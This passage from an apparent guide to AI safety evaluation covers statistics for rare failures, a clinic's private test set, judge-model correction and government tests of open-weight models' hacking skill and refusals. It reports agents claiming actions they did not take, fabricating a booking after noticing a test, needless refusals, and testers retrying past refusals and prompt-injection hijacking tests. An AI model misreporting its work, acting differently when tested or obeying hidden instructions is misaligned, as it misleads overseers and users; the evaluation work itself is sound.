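| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

A lack of fault reports is good evidence against a fault rate of 1 in 100, but it is little help in telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. With these numbers, a million uses without a report would rule out fault rates above about 1 in 330, at 95% confidence.

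Only some of those uses are relevant to the clinic. If 1% of the million were messages describing an emergency, the lack of fault reports would be evidence about only 10,000 uses. That would rule out only a fault rate above 30%, but the clinic wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

The number of uses and the reporting rate are uncertain. Developers can't monitor models that run on other people's computers, as WYSU (2026) points out, and download counts are a poor substitute. The reporting rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will depend on the fault. Silence is better evidence against visible faults, such as crashes, than against plausible but wrong advice. Even if a hospital discovers such advice, it may not want to publicise it.

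A confirmed report is much more informative than silence because it proves the fault exists. If users report only one dangerous answer in 1,000, a single report also suggests that many others went unreported.

The clinic can measure the reporting rate among its own patients. Nurses could read a random sample of past replies, note the faulty ones and check how many of those patients complained. If the rate is 10%, the clinic would need about 30,000 emergency messages without a complaint to support its claim of fewer than one fault in 1,000. If nurses read every reply to an emergency message and caught every fault, about 3,000 replies without a fault would be enough.

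## Building a private test set for one deployment

If nurses review the assistant's replies only after they are sent, they find a fault only once a patient has received it. A private test set lets the clinic look for the same faults beforehand, in its own software and with messages like those its patients write. In August 2026 NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for tailoring tests to an application. The clinic still has to decide which failures could occur and how often it could accept them.

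### Choosing the harms and the messages

The clinic starts by listing possible harms with help from the people who would notice them, including nurses, booking staff and Spanish-speaking patients. Each entry should describe something a reader could find in a reply or a log. "Bad advice" is too vague, but a nurse can check whether a reply tells a patient with signs of a blood clot to wait. The list might also include giving one patient's details to another, inventing an appointment, obeying an instruction hidden in an attachment, and refusing a harmless question.

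The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea worded their criteria this way in a joint test of data leaks, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* by Baek, Noh and colleagues. They asked whether an email disclosed API keys (the codes that give software access to a service) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information".

The clinic then gathers four groups of messages:

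| Group | Where the messages come from | Number | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | The past year's log | 600 | How often the assistant fails in ordinary use |
| Emergencies | Old records and clinicians' own writing | 300 | Whether it misses urgent cases |
| Harmless look-alikes | Clinicians' own writing | 150 | Whether it refuses or raises the alarm needlessly |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks and attachments with hidden instructions | 50 | Whether it resists manipulation |

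A computer picks the random messages, one per patient, and staff must not swap out the dull or awkward ones. The clinic leaves out any message it used for fine-tuning, because the assistant has already learned from the nurses' replies to those. The clinic also changes names, dates and other identifying details, and attaches an invented patient record to each message, since the assistant normally reads the record before answering.

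A look-alike resembles a dangerous message but calls for an ordinary answer. A patient whose calf swells two weeks after knee surgery needs urgent care, while a runner whose calves both ache the day after a race usually doesn't. Without look-alikes, a test of emergencies would give a perfect score to an assistant that sent everyone to hospital.

### Writing the labels

Before seeing any replies, two clinicians independently write down what a safe reply to each message must and must not do. For the message about the swollen calf, the reply must tell the patient to get care that day and must not suggest waiting. If the clinicians disagree, a third decides. When the clinicians later grade the replies, they shouldn't know which model wrote each one.

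The statistics in the rest of this section treat the clinicians' verdict as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this assumes people either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. If the clinic's two clinicians still disagree about 5% of replies, the test can't measure a failure rate of 0.5% with any confidence.

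The labels also need a rule for garbled replies. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), 6.10% of a gpt-oss model's answers were gibberish, so its failure rate depended heavily on whether gibberish counted as a failure. For the clinic, a garbled reply to an emergency is a failure because it delays care.

### What 600 safe replies show

Suppose the assistant answers all 600 random messages safely. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.995^600, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. So 0.5% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. With more than 30 trials, there is a simple approximation:

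upper bound = 3 / number of trials without a failure

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. The clean result can't rule out a failure rate of 0.5%, which would mean 100 failures a month across the 20,000 messages the clinic's patients send.

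The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as a way to compare options, because its pessimism builds up when people combine several bounds. If one model gave 300 safe replies and another gave 600, their bounds would be 1% and 0.5%, but the difference would reflect only the amount of testing.

The calculation holds only if the 600 messages are a random sample of real use. Suppose 2% of patients' messages raise two problems, and the assistant fails on a quarter of those messages and no others. Its failure rate is 0.5%. If nurses wrote 6,000 test messages with one problem each, they would never see a failure. The formula would then give a bound of 0.05%, a tenth of the true rate.

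Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that test inputs must represent those in deployment, however large the sample is. Old messages meet this requirement only roughly, because patients wrote them to nurses and may write differently to an assistant that replies within seconds. A short pilot, in which nurses check each of the assistant's drafts before it goes out, would give the clinic a better sample.

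The bound for a subgroup depends on how many of its messages are in the sample. If a tenth of the messages are in Spanish, the sample has about 60 of them, and 60 safe replies give an upper bound of 5%. To make the same claim for Spanish messages as for all messages, the clinic would need a random sample of 600 Spanish messages.

### Rare emergencies

If 1% of messages describe an emergency, a random sample of 600 contains about six. Even if the model replies safely to all six, its failure rate on emergencies could still be as high as 39%. To support its claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, the clinic would need about 3,000 emergency messages, which would take 15 months to collect at 200 a month.

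This is why clinicians write extra emergencies. But safe replies to 300 of these messages would support a bound of 1% only if the messages were as varied and difficult as real emergencies, and nobody can be sure they are. The clinic should therefore report the result separately, as a result on those 300 messages.

Pooling the groups would also give the wrong number of failures. Suppose the assistant fails on six of the 300 emergencies and none of the 600 random messages. The pooled rate is 6/900, or 0.67%, which would suggest 133 failures a month and be hard to act on because it doesn't show what kind of failures they are. The rate on emergencies is 2%, so with 200 emergencies a month, about four would be delayed, which would be a good reason not to launch.

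Kaur shows that a clean benchmark result is only weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which still leaves it a 43% chance.

A test that separates good models from bad ones more sharply needs far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, which uses invented figures, an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and an acceptable model fails it 10% of the time. A single pass then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. This suggests writing test messages in which the emergency is easy to miss. Almost any model will respond properly to "I think I'm having a stroke", so a message about parking that mentions a swollen calf in its last line is more likely to expose an unsafe one.

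### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

At a minute per reply, nurses could read 600 replies in ten hours, so the clinic doesn't need a judge model to run the test once. It will want one if it repeats the test after every change.

Before relying on the judge, the clinic compares its verdicts with those of clinicians on a separate set of replies. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. If the judge flags 90 of 100 unsafe replies and passes 196 of 200 safe ones, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.98.

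The judge then flags 18 of the 600 test replies, an observed failure rate of 3%. The correction is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the estimate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. That is about seven unsafe replies, six of which the judge caught. The other 12 flags were false alarms, because the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies and nearly all replies are safe. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

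The estimate is quite uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the calibration labels. Here it runs from 0 to about 3.8%, or up to 760 failures a month. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from having only 200 safe replies to estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each type first, then using those results to decide which type needs more labels.

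It would take nurses less time to read only the 18 flagged replies and a random sample of the others. Reading the flagged replies would remove the false alarms, and the sample could reveal failures the judge missed.

If the judge flags none of the 600 replies, it is probably not working as it did during calibration. With a specificity of 0.98, the clinic should expect about 12 false alarms even from a perfect assistant. With no flags at all, the formula gives an impossible rate of −2.3%.

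*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, warns that a failure rate of 0% measured by a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also labelled some of the answers. It found a recall of about 0.2 for patterns of failure. If the clinic's judge caught only a fifth of unsafe replies and never raised a false alarm, no flags in 600 replies would give an upper bound on the unsafe rate of 3 / (600 × 0.2), or 2.5%, which is five times the bound from clinicians' own reading.

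High overall agreement with clinicians can hide such a weakness. When 1% of replies are unsafe, a judge that passes everything agrees with the clinicians 99% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found a related problem in comparisons based on numerical ratings. For many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly.

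Finding 100 unsafe replies for calibration is difficult if the assistant rarely fails. The clinic could take some from a weaker model or ask clinicians to write them, but their mistakes may be cruder and easier for the judge to catch than the assistant's own plausible ones. The judge's measured sensitivity would then be too high. The clinic should also use different replies for adjusting the judge's instructions and for measuring its accuracy. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely separate these two sets.

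### Setting the pass mark

The clinic should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the test. Otherwise, staff who see one failure may persuade themselves that one failure was always acceptable.

A rule of no failures in 600 random messages is simple but strict. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well below the 0.5% limit, would fail this test almost half the time. The clinic can allow a failure or two and keep the same upper bound if it tests more messages:

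| Failures allowed | Random messages to test | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | About 950 | 75% |
| 2 | About 1,260 | 87% |

The other groups need their own pass marks. The clinic might allow no failures on emergencies, because each one could leave a patient waiting too long, but accept up to ten false alarms on the 150 look-alikes. It should also decide who can stop the launch and what happens if the assistant passes on one group and fails on another.

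### Running each message several times

An assistant that answers a message safely once may not do so the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Each answer was labeled as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

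Temperature had a large effect on how stable the verdicts were. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Some of the changes in verdict came from the judge rather than the model. Stability also depended on the subject, and was lowest for requests for copyrighted text and highest for requests about self-harm.

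Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee consistent safety. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models failed about 5.5% of the time at that setting. The clinic should test at the temperature it will use with patients, and five runs per message would be a reasonable start. Five runs have a 67% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in five.

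Repeated runs can't replace new messages, however. Suppose the assistant always handles 99% of messages safely and fails half the time on the other 1%, so its overall failure rate is 0.5%. With one run of 600 messages, the standard error of the estimated rate (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.29 percentage points. Running the same messages five times reduces it to 0.22 points. Testing 3,000 different messages once each requires the same number of responses and reduces it to 0.13 points.

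Evaluators can separate these two sources of uncertainty with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each AI model is. It also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies this method to the results of 22 models on three capability benchmarks.

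NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which the models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each problem more consistently, but their performance varied more between problems, so an evaluator would learn more from adding problems than from repeating them. Repeated runs would be more useful on logic problems, where the models were less consistent.

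The clinic could use the method to decide whether to spend its next week writing new messages or rerunning old ones. Difficulty estimates could also flag a message that every model fails, which may be mislabeled. But the method relies on extra assumptions about the data, and two or three failures in 600 messages would give it little evidence, so the clinic would do better to read those failures.

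### Comparing two models

If the clinic is choosing between two models, it should run both on the same messages and compare their results message by message. Suppose model A fails on 18 of the 600 random messages and model B fails on nine:

| | B safe | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 581 | 1 |
| A fails | 10 | 8 |

The models differ on only 11 messages. If they were equally safe, each of the 11 would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split as uneven as ten to one would occur about 1% of the time (McNemar's test). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates is 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points. If the clinic treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would be −0.2 to 3.2 points, and the clinic couldn't tell which model was safer.

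Pairing makes the comparison more precise because models tend to do badly on the same messages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this gain in precision "free", since it takes no extra testing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the gain for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The usual formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

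Clinicians should also read the 11 messages. If the one that only B failed describes a blood clot and the ten that only A failed are about opening hours, A may be the better choice.

Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to judge errors, because a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points ahead, but in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind.

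Applying the standard correction with one set of error rates for both models made things worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the mismatch. A different method, using labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its lead of about 15 points was too large. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and making a weaker claim when that accuracy is poor. For the clinic, this means labelling replies from both A and B.

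### One test built twice

Even a carefully specified test can give different results when someone else builds it. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes checked this in 2026. Each wrote six scenarios in which an AI agent handles sensitive data during routine work, such as processing a refund or booking a flight, with no attacker involved. Both then ran all 12 scenarios on the same three models, ten times each. They shared the criteria and the judge model, but each built its own software, tools and simulated user.

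The next table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's build | South Korea's build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A (closed) | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's | B (closed) | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's | C (open-weight) | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's | A (closed) | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's | B (closed) | 36.4% | 31.7% |
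| South Korea's | C (open-weight) | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results are within five percentage points of each other, but Model B's results on Singapore's scenarios are 23 points apart. Nearly all of that gap is in correctness. Model B was fully safe in 100% of runs in Singapore's build and 98.3% in South Korea's, but fully correct in 58.3% and 35.0%, respectively. A reader would have reached the same conclusion about leaks from either build, but different conclusions about whether Model B could do the job.

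Similar totals can also hide differences in how much was tested. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked a safety criterion "not applicable" when the agent didn't reach the relevant step. For Model C on South Korea's scenarios, they marked 2.5% of safety criteria this way in Singapore's build and 19.1% in South Korea's. If the clinic's assistant crashes before it opens a patient's record, the clinic should note that privacy wasn't tested.

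Baek and colleagues describe other problems that the clinic could run into:

- The simulated user, another language model, sometimes invented facts. In one run it supplied a made-up flight confirmation, which the agent then relied on.
- Agents sometimes reported actions they had not taken, such as attaching a handbook to an email. The clinic should check the appointment calendar and not just the assistant's reply.
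- Good work and safe work often diverged. When a pushy customer asked about a late delivery in Singapore's build, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run but were never fully safe.
- On rare occasions, all in one flight-booking scenario, an agent remarked that it seemed to be in a test. In one such run it made up a booking, and in another it looked for a test payment button.

Human reviewers checked the judge's verdicts on a tenth of the runs. In Singapore's build, they agreed with it on 99.3% of individual criteria but only 91.7% of whole runs, because one wrong verdict among a dozen criteria can change a run's result. The judge's accuracy therefore has to be measured on whole replies, the unit the clinic reports.

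The clinic can't afford to build its test twice, but a colleague could rebuild 20 of the messages from the written instructions and run them. Any differences would help show where the instructions are ambiguous. The main test should go through the software that patients will use, with the same filters, tools and standing instructions.

### Keeping the test secret and current

A hosted judge model would expose the test even though the assistant runs on the clinic's own server, because the clinic would have to send every message, reply and rubric to the judge's provider. The clinic's rules also forbid sending patient data outside. A local judge avoids both problems but may be less accurate, which is another reason to measure its errors. Staff can leak test items too, by pasting a failed message into a public chatbot to ask how to fix the assistant's instructions.

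A large developer is unlikely to train on one clinic's 1,100 messages. The clinic is more likely to do so itself, by adding test messages to its next round of fine-tuning. It should keep the test set separate from its training data, limit access to a few people who don't work on the assistant, and search new training data for copies and near-copies.

A group of clinics could also have an outside body hold a shared test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that lets outside experts contribute data, which NIST hides from developers and uses to test leading models. The clinics could contribute invented messages and learn which base model handles them best. Each clinic would still have to test its own fine-tuned copy.

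Repeated testing can make an assistant look safer than it is, even when the test set is private. Suppose the clinic tries ten versions of its instructions, each with a true failure rate of 0.5%, and tests each on a fresh random sample of 600 messages. Each version has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, so there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. If the clinic instead reuses one set of 600 messages and rewrites the instructions after each failure, it can eventually pass without making the assistant any safer on other messages.

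To prevent this, the clinic can divide its messages into a practice set, which staff use as often as they like, and a final set, which they run only when they are ready to launch. They should record every run on the final set. Once staff have used a message from the final set to fix a fault, they should move it to the practice set.

Test writers' blind spots are harder to deal with, because people can't write tests for problems they haven't thought of. Clinicians tend to describe symptoms clearly and in a sensible order, while a worried patient may misspell the drug, leave out the operation and mention the swollen leg last. Complaints, near misses and real emergency messages are therefore better models for test items than textbook cases. After launch, the clinic can compare how often the assistant fails on real emergencies and on the written ones. If it fails more often on the real ones,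 the written ones were too easy.

The test also needs new messages as patients, medicines and clinic services change. The clinic might replace a quarter of the final set every three months with randomly chosen recent messages and newly discovered problems. A change in the score could then come from the new messages or from a change to the assistant. With an open-weight model, the clinic can find out which by keeping the old version and running it on the new messages.

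## Private tests run by governments, auditors and developers

When a government, an auditor or a developer keeps a test secret, outsiders see only the score and whatever the tester publishes about the method. Secrecy makes it hard to train a model on the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions were sensible and the grading was right.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

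The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests leading AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In DeepSeek's own published results, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

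Both figures measure capability, such as skill at coding and maths, so neither shows whether V4 Pro is safe. But developers and outside testers could disagree about safety for the same reasons, so it helps to know where the six months came from.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks, including two that it had reason to think developers had not trained on. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden checks test the result. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a "semi-private" version that a few outside parties may have seen. The table shows five of the nine.

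| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |

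V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark and 16 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Contamination could explain the difference, or PortBench may test a skill that V4 Pro lacks. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark that DeepSeek left out of its own report, so DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the disagreement. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the puzzles.)

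To turn the scores into months, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's ability scale and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which makes Opus's odds of solving a given task about three times as high. CAISI gave equal weight to each of its five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. The two non-public benchmarks, out of nine, therefore carry about 30% of the weight, so most of the evidence for the eight-month figure comes from tests that anyone can rerun.

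CAISI also says that it pre-committed to its suite, fixing the list of benchmarks before it saw the results. This prevents selective reporting, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally good, and the measured difference between them on any one benchmark varies by about 5 points through chance. A developer who runs 20 benchmarks and reports only the five most favorable to its own model will appear to be about 6 points ahead.

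Pre-commitment protects CAISI's overall estimate from this, but not a chart on the same page that contrasts DeepSeek's results with CAISI's own. In that chart, CAISI included only benchmarks from its suite on which V4 Pro lagged, so a reader who looked only at the chart would overestimate the gap.

### GLM-5.2: one model, several answers

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) includes safety results for the open-weight model, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It reports on private tests of hijacking, cyberattack requests and biology questions, and on refusals in a public benchmark of exploit development (turning a software flaw into a usable attack).

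| Test | What the model faced | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, known attacks | Instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking, tailored attacks | New attacks that an automated system developed against each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US ones |
| Cyberattack requests | 30 single requests with an openly malicious purpose, with and without a jailbreak | Refused most |
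| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
| Biology questions | Sensitive questions, with and without a jailbreak | Answered more often than US models and less often than other Chinese ones |

The two cyber results seem to conflict because they come from different kinds of request. CAISI stated a malicious purpose in its 30 requests, because many hacking tasks are also legitimate work for defenders. In the exploit tasks, the model received a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. A security researcher might ask for the same thing. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse requests that sound criminal but accept the same kind of work when the request doesn't mention a crime.

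This has both benefits and risks for a deployer. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when American models refused to help it investigate a break-in, but an attacker can also get the model's help just by leaving out the malicious purpose.

Both tests are small. With 30 requests, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model complied with three of them, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be from about 2% to 27%. A model that refused none of ten exploit tasks could still have a true refusal rate of up to 26%. The cyber set can distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that refuses almost nothing, but it can't rank two models that both refuse most requests.

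CAISI used judge models to decide whether each cyber answer fully complied, and also counted the keywords in it that were relevant to the request. The keyword count matters because a jailbroken model may agree to help but write nothing useful. For GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail. In biology, CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but wrong answer counts as dangerous.

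CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any added filter. The comparison fairly reflects what a user gets from each model, but it doesn't show whether Z.AI's safety training was worse than the American companies'. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals in place, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

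Z.AI had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, hijacking or cyber capability. It did publish coding results, which placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had built. As with V4 Pro, the developer rated its model more highly than CAISI did.

The hijacking test is the most relevant to the clinic because its assistant reads attachments that patients upload. GLM-5.2 is far too big for the clinic's server, and government testers are unlikely to test a 24-billion-parameter model, but the clinic can copy the method. CAISI chose the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, for the same reason that the clinic keeps its practice and final messages separate.

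### Other tests of GLM-5.2

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit group, in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The hacking result matches CAISI's result on exploit tasks, but GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests. The most likely explanation for the difference is that SaferAI's tasks did not include a stated malicious purpose. Either SaferAI's result or the result from CAISI's 30 requests would, on its own, mislead a reader about how often GLM-5.2 refuses.

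SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. The attempt provided information about the model's refusals but no capability score. CAISI avoids this problem by turning closed models' filters off when it measures capability and on when it measures what the models will do for the public. Readers of a private result need to know which setting the tester used.

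The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did about as well as Opus 4.6. CAISI had also found the two models' cyber skills comparable, using different tasks. In the UK institute's long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, an older model. The institute considers this result weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

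Safeguards barely hindered the British tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame these refusals by retrying a few times. A test that allowed only one attempt would have counted those tasks as refused.

Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers with short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on the short tasks. This result fits the British finding, though long tasks may just be harder for every model.

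Together, these tests are fairly strong evidence that GLM-5.2 was a capable hacking assistant that rarely refused technical work. There is much less evidence about how it responds to an openly malicious request, and it comes mainly from one set of 30 items.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: the developer's test and the British one

Moonshot AI said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an unusual step meant to keep the open release from adding to what attackers could freely obtain. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's unpublished test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

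| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is a guess based on all four percentages matching whole numbers of tasks out of 21, though a multiple such as 42 would also fit. If there were only 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is far too large to be chance.

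If Moonshot published its test, outsiders could use the released weights to check the 81.0%, but not the 90.5%, because Moonshot has not released that build. The claim that filtering reduced the model's hacking skills therefore depends entirely on the word of Moonshot, which benefits from it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Filtering the data for that extra training can't remove what K3 had already learned, so it is a weaker measure than keeping a whole field out of the training data from the start.

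UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Kimi with a closed Anthropic model from June. The institute used three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up and gives the number of complete attacks.

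| Range | Where the model starts | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus software | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, facing one deliberately vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | A network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

On the first range, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. "Comparable" here means the institute found no clear difference. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the test could easily have missed a real gap in either direction.

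K3.1 Pro refused none of the testers' requests, and they did not need to jailbreak or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. The institute had disabled Mythos 5's safeguards, so the result shows that the two models have similar skills, not that they are equally easy to misuse. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos and monitors how they use it.

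The British result is compatible with Moonshot's claim to have reduced the model's hacking skills, because the two tests measured different things. Moonshot measured how often the model could exploit a software flaw. The British institute measured whether it could carry out a whole attack, from a first foothold to control of the network, and did not test exploit development. A model could lose some skill at writing exploits and still do well on a network where the attack depends on stolen passwords and insecure settings.

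Whether a model will comply with a request is a separate question. Moonshot's percentages don't measure how often the model would refuse a stranger. The absence of refusals in the British test doesn't show how K3.1 Pro would respond to CAISI's openly malicious requests, which GLM-5.2 mostly refused. None of these tests covers how a model advises patients, which is what the clinic most wants to know.

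Unlike many real networks, the ranges also had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off an alarm and no cloud services. On the two Doing Life ranges, the designers had built in a route for the attacker. The institute does not think the results show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

### How quickly the July results aged

In July, UK AISI and CAISI had jointly tested Kimi K3, days before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the leading models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the public benchmark CAISI used for its exploit tasks. It gained full control of the target software in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for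 the best American models.

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) presented this gap as a challenge to American fears about Chinese models. Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, and by early December headlines reported that a Chinese open-weight model had matched Mythos.

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of comparison. In July the testers compared K3 with the newest closed models, and in December they compared K3.1 Pro with a six-month-old closed model. The newest closed models were still ahead in December. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The British institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap broadly held throughout.

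The level of skill that anyone could download changed. A hospital that put off improving its network security because it read in July that Kimi was well behind would have misused the finding. In the July assessment, K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, which the testers took to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended networks.

The July results remain valid for K3, since its published weights have not changed, but they don't transfer to the next version. The same is true of results for GLM-5.2, which Z.AI followed with GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI published a new assessment for that model on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could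 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has seen so far from an openly available model.

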